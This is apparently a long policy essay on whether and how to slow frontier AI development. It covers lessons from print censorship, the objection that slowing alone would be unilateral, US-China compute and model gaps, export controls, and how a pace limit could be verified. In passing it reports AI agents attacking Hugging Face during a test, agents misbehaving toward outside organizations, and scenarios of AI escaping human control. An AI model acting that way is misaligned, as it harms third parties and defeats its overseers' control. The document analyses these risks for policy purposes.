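The Stationers' guild is a strong precedent for critics who suspect AI companies of using caution to protect their profits. The guild stood to gain commercially from treating unlicensed printing as dangerous, and it enforced the rules that kept its competitors out. Any system that licenses a few AI developers needs protection against this conflict of interest, such as inspectors whom the developers neither choose nor pay.

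Europe's censors wanted to keep certain ideas out of circulation permanently. They almost never restricted printing to gain time, and they did not promise to lift the rules once readers were ready or study printing's dangers in the meantime. We can therefore learn little from their record about a temporary slowdown with a plan for ending it. The record does show how easily people in power can use a rule meant for public safety to protect themselves.

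The Spanish Inquisition had burned people for witchcraft, but it later helped restrain the witch hunts. After a mass witch trial in the Basque country in 1610, it sent one of its judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, to investigate. He questioned about 1,800 people, found no proof of witchcraft, and concluded that there had been no witches in the region until people began to talk and write about them. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted strict rules of evidence, and afterward it hardly ever executed anyone for witchcraft, although some local courts in Spain continued to do so. Salazar checked the claims instead of suppressing the books, which is the kind of institutional work Harari recommends.

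### The Ottoman ban that may not have happened

Opponents of restraint often cite the Ottoman Empire as a warning. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death, and the empire fell behind Europe as a result.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found the evidence for a ban very weak. Nobody has produced the text of either order. The story comes from European writers who repeated one another for centuries, and later historians treated it as established. Schwartz shows that historians have no good reason to assert a ban, though she doesn't prove that none existed. She argues that they accepted the story partly because they assumed Europe's path was the natural one and looked for an obstacle that must have kept others from following it.

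Much of the historical evidence counts against a general Ottoman ban on printing. Jewish refugees from Spain printed books in Istanbul from the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers later worked there too. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected merchants who imported books printed in Arabic. Muslims in the empire did not run a lasting press for books in Ottoman Turkish until Ibrahim Müteferrika obtained the sultan's permission in 1727. He printed only 17 works before he stopped in 1742.

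Other explanations for the delay are that scribes met the existing demand for books and that Arabic script, in which letters join and change shape, was expensive to set in type. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that sultans restrained printing to stay in power, because they relied on religious scholars to legitimize their rule and printing would have weakened those scholars.

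If low demand explains most of the delay, the Ottoman case provides no evidence about the effects of a ban. If the rulers' interests explain it, the case resembles the Index and the Stationers. It would also be an example of a state holding back a useful technology for more than two centuries, which contradicts the common claim that such restraint is impossible. An opponent who cites the Ottomans to show that bans are ruinous therefore can't also claim that bans never work.

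### Why the press was harder to control than frontier AI

By 1500, printers had opened shops in more than 200 European towns. They worked independently, and if the authorities drove a printer out of one town, he could start again in another with a wooden press, metal type, ink and paper. No government controlled the supply of any of these across Europe.

Frontier AI is much more concentrated than printing was. A handful of companies build the most capable models, using advanced chips and very large data centers, so the failures of press censorship are weak evidence that governments could not slow frontier AI. They are better evidence that governments could not restrict models whose weights a developer has already published, because people can run those in any country that tolerates them.

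Slowing the training of frontier models also differs from press censorship in its purpose. Press censors had to judge thousands of texts to decide which ideas people could read, while a government could slow training without reading anyone's opinions. It could still abuse the power, for example by demanding that approved models favor its views, but limiting the speed of development doesn't require this.

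### How long people had to adapt

Ada Palmer, who teaches history at the University of Chicago, offers a calmer reading of this history in *We are an information revolution species* (2023). She argues that people have lived in an information revolution for twenty generations. It came in stages, beginning with the bulky Bibles Gutenberg printed in the 1450s. Printers were producing slim pocket books forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers followed twenty years after that. By 1517, Luther's Ninety-Five Theses could be in print in London 17 days after he released them in Wittenberg, and people could still remember scribes taking six months to make one book.

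Palmer thinks each generation learned to live with its new media, including the fakes. The propaganda of the World Wars looks clumsy today because people learned to see through it. She expects AI to threaten many livelihoods, as printing threatened the scribes'. She compares AI to a precious drink poured into a leaky cup, and wants governments to fix the cup with better safety nets and a fairer copyright system.

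The book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) is suspicious of this language. She calls her title, *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, a slogan that AI promoters have taken up, and she objects to a view of history in which one technology after another frees people from their limitations. Palmer does describe AI as "democratization", but she doesn't think a technology achieves this by itself. She insists that good results depend on policy and describes the print revolution as often terrifying.

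Palmer concedes that the AI revolution "will be faster", which seriously weakens her reassurance. A child born in the year of Gutenberg's first experiments would have been old by the time of Luther's theses, and Mowshowitz observes that most Europeans could have lived through those decades and hardly noticed the press. The press also improved very slowly. Printers in 1800 still used wooden hand presses much like Gutenberg's, which printed about 200 sheets an hour. The first big leap came in 1814, when *The Times* of London began printing more than 1,000 an hour by steam. People had three and a half centuries to get used to essentially the same machine, whereas the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic happened within a couple of years.

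Palmer answers that people now understand safety nets, which Gutenberg's contemporaries did not. This is a good answer for scribes, actors and accountants who lose work, but safety nets would not help against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Governments also still need time to build them. Cowen himself expects the hardest part of AI to be the psychological, social and institutional adjustment, according to Fortune. If he is right, that is a reason to want slower change, though he would probably reply that slow-moving industries and bureaucracies already delay it plenty.

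Europe survived the harm that came with printing, but the harm was terrible. The Thirty Years' War, which began as a religious conflict in 1618, killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands. The survivors could still make peace, write new laws and answer bad books with better ones, because printing presses had no power to stop them. The case for slowing AI rests largely on failures that would leave people unable to recover in this way, and the history of printing includes no such failure.

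### Whether AI is a technology like print

Some researchers think those fears misunderstand what AI is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue that language models are a new way for people to use what others have written, rather than minds in the making. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text into something a person can ask questions.

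On this view, fear of a superintelligent agent distracts people from more familiar problems, such as who profits from the condensed knowledge, whether the people who wrote the originals get anything, and whether culture will become more uniform if everyone consults the same few models. Societies dealt with such problems in print by inventing editors, copyright and libel law, and they would have to do something similar for AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

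Farrell and colleagues explain well where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, and why it can sound like an expert without having done an expert's work. But they were writing about models, and companies now run those models as agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face drew on human writing, as a chatbot does, but they also carried out an attack, which no printing press has done.

Calling something a social technology doesn't make it safe, either. Markets crash even though nobody wants them to, and officials in a bureaucracy can end up serving a goal that none of them would choose. If AI is a technology of this kind, as the four scholars propose, people have good reason to ask whether they can still correct it.

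Harari states the contrast with earlier inventions most directly. "Every previous technology" was only a tool, in his view. He told Gardels that an AI, unlike a press or a bomb, starts to make decisions itself, and eventually decides "which new AIs to develop". He uses the comparison with the press to warn about information but rejects it as a guide to what AI is, and a chapter of *Nexus* is about how computers differ from printing presses. He would expect the harm from AI to be harder to contain than the witch hunts.

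The idea that AI could develop AI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1964 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Printing helped inventors by spreading technical knowledge, but people still had to design every new press.

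People also still do much of the work of building AI. Narayanan points out that in a chart Anthropic published in September, the highest level of automation was still at zero, and that even this level seemed to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, not an AI building its own successor. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and suspects that AI could worsen the slowdown by steering everyone toward similar ideas.

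If Narayanan is right, the printing press is still a reasonable guide to how offices, schools and courts will absorb today's models. The July incident shows that it is already a poor guide to what AI agents may do during a test, and it would be no guide at all to an AI that designed its successor without human involvement.

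## The objection that slowing would be unilateral

Someone can believe AI is developing too fast and still think slowing down alone would be a mistake. In a *unilateral slowdown*, one company or country holds back while its rivals carry on. Critics say this only changes who is in front.

If the most careful AI company slowed down, its customers, investors and researchers would drift to its competitors, and within months a company that spends less on safety would have the best model. That company would then set the industry's habits and influence governments. The world would get the same AI at about the same time, but from people who worry less about it.

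Between countries the stakes are higher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and fears that authoritarian rulers could use it to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. A dictator with obedient AI would not depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so his rule might never end. He adds that every month of lead also matters for safety, because the danger is greatest when democracies and autocracies are racing so closely that they dare not be cautious. If he is right, a democracy that gives up its lead brings about the kind of race that advocates of slowing fear.

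The objection has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The rivals will not slow down too.
2. They can catch up.
3. It matters, for safety or for freedom, who leads.
4. Losing the lead does more harm than the extra safety work does good.

A government can address premise 1 for its own country's companies by passing a law that binds all of them, as Amodei wants Congress to do. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, but countries sometimes hold back without a treaty. Grace cites human cloning and genetic engineering, which countries have barely pursued even though doing so might make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. These examples are only modestly encouraging, because AI already has far more money behind it than cloning ever did. Grace also points out that if fear of China were all that kept the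 United States from slowing, China could propose a mutual slowdown and the Americans would accept.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American companies are nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October, with Google's best model close behind. Premise 2 therefore holds for companies. A company that slows down alone should expect a rival to pass it within weeks or months.

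The distance to China is harder to measure. Several leading Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a rough guide. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights were released. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4, 64 days after a Claude model had reached its level. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because it increases each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

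Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch, found that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private results are probably the better guide. The writer Dan Wang, in *America and China*, an essay for Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months.

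A follower can be dangerous without catching up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Barry estimates that in about half a year, anyone may be able to download a model that can hack as well as today's best closed models.

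All these figures leave out models that the public cannot use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lead longer, but followers have private models too. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before it released the weights, so Raschka's gap of 64 days was 52 for paying customers. That same day, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that another index placed it second in the world, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

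Anthropic's decision to suspend the general release of new frontier models will make public measurements of the gap even less reliable. If the company keeps improving its models in private while Moonshot releases its own, the measured gap will shrink even if the real one grows. A government deciding whether it can risk a slowdown needs to know the real gap, and for now it has to rely on the companies for that figure.

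### Chips and export controls

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Wang also puts the ratio at about 7 to 1, while others put it at 9 or 10 to 1. The ratio depends partly on whether one counts only chips inside China or also those Chinese companies rent abroad.

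RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how Chinese models can nearly match American ones despite China having much less computing power. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese company with far less compute can still train one excellent model, but it cannot test as many ideas or serve as many customers. This handicap grows as AI takes over more of the research, because compute then determines how many AI systems a company can run as researchers.

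China is unlikely to make up the shortage soon with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China does have an advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a very large expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap.

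Until recently Chinese companies also relied on American technology, which Parekh says they got in three ways: they used Nvidia chips smuggled into China, rented Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and trained their own models on the output of American ones. In November, the US government and the American AI companies acted to restrict all three. A rule that took effect on November 19, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a license for data centers abroad that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

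How much this matters depends on enforcement. The research firm Rhodium Group modeled two policies in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2:

| American policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry does badly | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent American compute through US cloud firms | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls and withdraw licenses for Nvidia's H200 | 12 | 17 | 5 |

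Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two. It also presents the opposing view of Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November at the board's request and had argued that tighter controls only push China to make its own chips sooner. He seems to have had a point about the long run, since in the model even strict controls leave the American advantage at 5 to 1 by 2030 if Chinese factories do well. That is still a larger advantage than under the looser policy if the factories do equally well.

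### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival, and both normally progress at the same speed. The leader then halves its speed while the rival keeps going as before. After twelve months, the rival has made twelve months of progress and the leader six, so they are level. The leader has spent twelve months on work that would normally have taken six, which gives it six extra months for safety.

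A leader that slows down gains extra time equal to its lead, however much it slows. If it is six months ahead and stops completely, the rival catches up after six months, so the leader gains six months. If it slows by only a tenth, the rival needs five years to catch up, but the leader still gains only six months, spread over those five years. Its speed therefore affects only when it uses the extra time. Since safety work is likely to be most useful close to the point where AI automates AI research, an opponent of slowing now can reasonably argue that a leader should save its lead until then, if it can recognize the moment soon enough.

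The calculation changes if the rival advances partly by copying the leader. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation of its models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls this freeriding. A rival that relies on copying slows down when the leader does. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, it loses a quarter of its speed when the leader halves its own. The rival then takes 24 months to catch up, and the leader gains 12 months instead of six.

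In general, if the lead is *L* and the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying is *c*, the leader gains *L*/(1 − *c*). In months:

| Lead at the start | No copying | Half from copying | Three quarters from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. Raschka's figure suggests that the United States leads China by about three months. With that lead, it could gain a year by slowing unilaterally only if three quarters of Chinese progress came from copying. With a lead of nine months, Wang's upper figure, one quarter of that progress would be enough.

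Nobody has measured that share, but there is indirect evidence that it is large. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this should make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, Chinese developers working only from their own ideas should be falling further behind every month. Raschka's figures show no such trend. DeepSeek's R1 model was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. Copying would explain how they keep up, but so might more efficient methods, or Parrack's estimate may be too high. To the extent that Anthropic is right about distillation, though, its complaint is also a reason to think that it can slow down without losing its lead.

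A rival can also erase a lead, however large, by stealing the weights of the leader's best model. A company that races ahead with poor security may therefore advance its rivals as well as itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and says frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. He counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

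### Whether it matters who leads

Amodei's account of the "Race to the Top" weakens the objection as it applies to companies. He concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic could do most of the good it hopes to do without being first. A company that fell far behind, however, would lack the revenue and models needed for frontier safety research.

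Anthropic has described two ways the race between countries could stand in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic adds that China is most likely to cooperate on safety in the first scenario. Few people outside the Chinese government would prefer the second, and premise 3 is hard to deny with respect to freedom.

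The objection assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Grace argues that it makes little sense to race to be the one who has to solve alignment if nobody is close to solving it, and even less if racing leaves less time to try. An AI that escaped human control would serve neither Washington nor Beijing, so some advocates of slowing say that such a race has no winner. They are right if AI is certain to be uncontrollable, but hardly anyone in government is certain of that, and Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. People who think there is a fair chance of keeping control still have reason to care who has it.

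Premise 4 then depends on how the two dangers compare. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance that an authoritarian state gets to superintelligence first by 10 percentage points, and that this outcome would be half as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone. The slowdown is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 5 points. If authoritarian supremacy would be only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 1 point. The required reduction is larger if the rival is also careless, since its AI would be more likely to escape.

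According to Rhodium Group, full recursive self-improvement might give whoever reaches it first a decisive lead, or its effects might play out gradually. If they are gradual, a country that falls a few months behind can recover, and the objection is much weaker. If the lead is decisive, falling behind could be permanent, but development that fast would also leave the least time to notice that something had gone wrong.

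### Slowing without giving up the lead

Parrack thinks the United States can pace its AI research and still keep its lead over China. By pacing he means running research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He thinks America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that an American company level with its Chinese rival could match the rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. If the American company were 1.9 times as fast and halved its speed, it would still move at 95 percent of the rival's pace, and a six-month lead would take ten years to disappear.

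He also considers the case where the models stay roughly equal. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China puts half a unit into research. If the Americans match that, they have 8.5 units left for using AI in the economy and the military, against China's half unit, an advantage of 17 to 1. Scott Alexander argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the race into compute, models and applications, so a country can be cautious about models without stopping work on the other two.

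Rushing also causes delays and other problems, so a steadier pace might have lost OpenAI no time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set the company back by weeks to months, and that it has had to notify more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents.

There are good objections to this argument. American compute is split among competing companies, whereas China might pool its own, a point Parrack himself takes up. Raschka's figures also show a steady gap, which is hard to reconcile with Parrack's argument. If compute let American companies move nearly twice as fast, the gap should have widened by now, so it would be rash to count on that margin during a slowdown. The whole argument also depends on export controls, which could leak or which a president could trade away.

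Amodei accepts that last condition and also wants to slow China by tightening the controls. Mowshowitz agrees and backs the same three bills on chips. Parrack's figures imply that halving a developer's compute slows its research by about 30 percent. If controls slowed the rival in the earlier example by that much while the leader ran at half speed, the rival would need about 30 months to catch up instead of 12, and the leader would gain about 15 months for safety. This is the most convincing reply to the objection as it applies to countries, but it depends on the controls remaining effective.

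Another possibility is to slow only the most dangerous work. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps to build the next one. A company could still sell its existing products during the wait, so it would keep its revenue. But if METR is right about how much AI's help has sped up Anthropic, this dangerous work is also what puts a company ahead. A company that gave up some of that help for 60 to 90 days after each model, while its rivals did not, would lose a good part of its speed.

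Developers can also make *conditional commitments*, promising to slow down if others do. A developer that makes such a promise gives up nothing if its rivals refuse, and rivals who were racing only out of fear lose that excuse. The approach fails if each side waits for the other to move first. One remedy is a promise that takes effect for everyone once a named group of companies has signed it. The signatories would still need a way to tell whether the others were keeping their word.

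Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, only a leader has to slow, and it gives up a lead that it actually has. This is sensible when one company is clearly ahead. But when several companies are close together and all have models that outsiders have not seen, each could honestly believe that another is ahead. If every company adopted this policy, possibly none would stop.

### What Anthropic has done alone

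Anthropic has nevertheless begun to slow some of its work without waiting for its rivals. It is postponing its next model by six weeks or more to give itself time to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

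A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company with a lead as short as the one CA23 predicts for Anthropic, which is under a month. Six weeks is also nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in December.

To people who want AI development to stop, a 14-day wait is trivial. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to twelve weeks.

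Both reactions make sense, because a company with a small lead has little to give up and can gain little time by giving it up. Anthropic's delay could still do some good if it makes similar rules easier to impose on everyone. Mowshowitz doubts that the company can always be relied on to help with that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he credits it with sometimes doing the right thing at substantial sacrifice, but he also criticizes a leaked draft of a bill it had written, which would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than nothing.

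Anthropic plans to have a policy on the pace of its research by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its postponed training could also begin that month. If OpenAI or Google has pulled well ahead by then, opponents of unilateral slowing will have a much better example than any they have now.

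## Whether rivals could slow down together and check on each other

A joint slowdown is the usual answer to the objection that anyone who slows down alone will fall behind. If the United States and China slowed by the same amount, neither would lose ground to the other. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic. But each side would need *verification*, a check by an outside party on whether the other is keeping its promise.

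### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, the seventh of which is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese version alongside the White House's, which announces the same two steps in almost the same words. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but this is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to AI far better than the best humans.

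The channel would let one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it would not set any limits. Days before the dialogue was due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government also can't warn the other about something its own companies have missed, as OpenAI at first missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

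Trump opposes slowing down on the grounds that the United States is ahead. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*, and he dismissed fears about the technology as the work of "very negative forces". A week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down proposals for closer cooperation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

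The Chinese government was still hostile to Amodei's proposal. TechRadar reports that Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. To Beijing, a slowdown on those terms could easily look like a plan to keep China behind. But in the remarks quoted, Guo criticized confrontation rather than caution, and Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

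Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on November 10, he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that they have made no commitment to slow development. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase deserves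 little weight until one of the governments publishes a text.

The two countries are still fighting over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. The American rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad took effect the day the leaders met, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect such measures to strain the relationship. Amodei, who wants both the controls and the cooperation, applauded the hotline in his November essay.

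An opponent of slowing can fairly say that the governments are discussing accidents, not speed. Still, the evidence doesn't support the common claim that China would never agree to a joint slowdown, because the American president has not offered one. Sharing test methods is also a sensible way to prepare for a slowdown, since two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they measure it the same way.

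### How inspectors could check a limit

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Large purchases, and chips that have left their declared site | Smuggled chips, unrecorded production, and what any chip is computing | Sales records exist; location checks are new |
| Inspecting data centers | Large undeclared sites, and missing chips at declared ones | Small or disguised sites | Satellite imaging is routine; checking the computation is still mostly research |
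| Reporting large training runs | What honest developers are building | Runs that nobody reports | Law in some places, with no international version |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken promises | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | A few laws, none of which protects people in both countries |
| Placing evaluators inside companies | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Whatever the company withholds | A few months old |

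Chips are the easiest thing to count because only a handful of factories make the most advanced ones. An inspector could compare the factories' output with the number of chips at declared sites. Smuggling shows how hard this would be in practice. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 smuggled chips all matched Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, and ran together at 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in three and a half months, roughly as many as the largest training runs of 2025 took.

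Timing a chip's replies can also help to show where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This would expose a chip that had moved from Texas to Shanghai. It wouldn't reveal what the chip was computing, and a smuggler could leave it disconnected. American export controls give Washington better records of where American chips go, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which it would have to let foreigners count.

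Satellite images easily show a data center the size of a small town, with its cooling equipment and power lines, but they are much less useful for finding smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by ten thousand American homes, and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Such a cluster would need four years to match the largest training runs of 2025, but only two months to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Secret sites are therefore a bigger problem for a limit set well below the frontier than for one set near it.

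An inspector who counts chips still can't tell whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Under one proposal, the developer would save copies of a model's weights throughout training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same result. Another proposal would restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but they couldn't all train one model together. Researchers have worked out parts of both methods, but nobody has shown that either would work against a government determined to cheat.

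Reporting is easier by comparison. European law already requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic has proposed American rules under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. The company also wants regulators to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace them with tests of capability. Reporting works only if developers comply, so it has to be combined with a way to catch those who don't.

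People inside a project may be the best means of catching violations. Training a frontier model takes many engineers, and one of them may talk. Since the beginning of 2026, California has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project would take a far greater risk, as would an American who revealed a classified one.

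Chip records, satellites and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project together than any one of them is alone. If each had a 50 percent chance of exposing it within a year, and each worked independently, the project would have a one in eight chance of staying hidden. The real chance is higher, because a state that took enough care to hide from one would probably hide from the others as well.

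How good the checks need to be depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. Its lead grows by one month for every two months it goes undetected. If inspectors catch it after six months, it is three months ahead, and the other country can respond. Imperfect verification may be enough for that kind of pact, but not near full recursive self-improvement if a three-month lead then could be decisive.

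### What embedded evaluators have found so far

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators, unlike ordinary outside testers, can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and question employees directly. They could easily check something like Anthropic's 14-day rule by looking at which models the company's researchers were using, and for what.

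Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. There are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work.

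METR's reports in November showed what such access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of research. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace.

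The arrangement has limits, since Anthropic redacted parts of the same reports. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to judge how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't see the withheld evidence.

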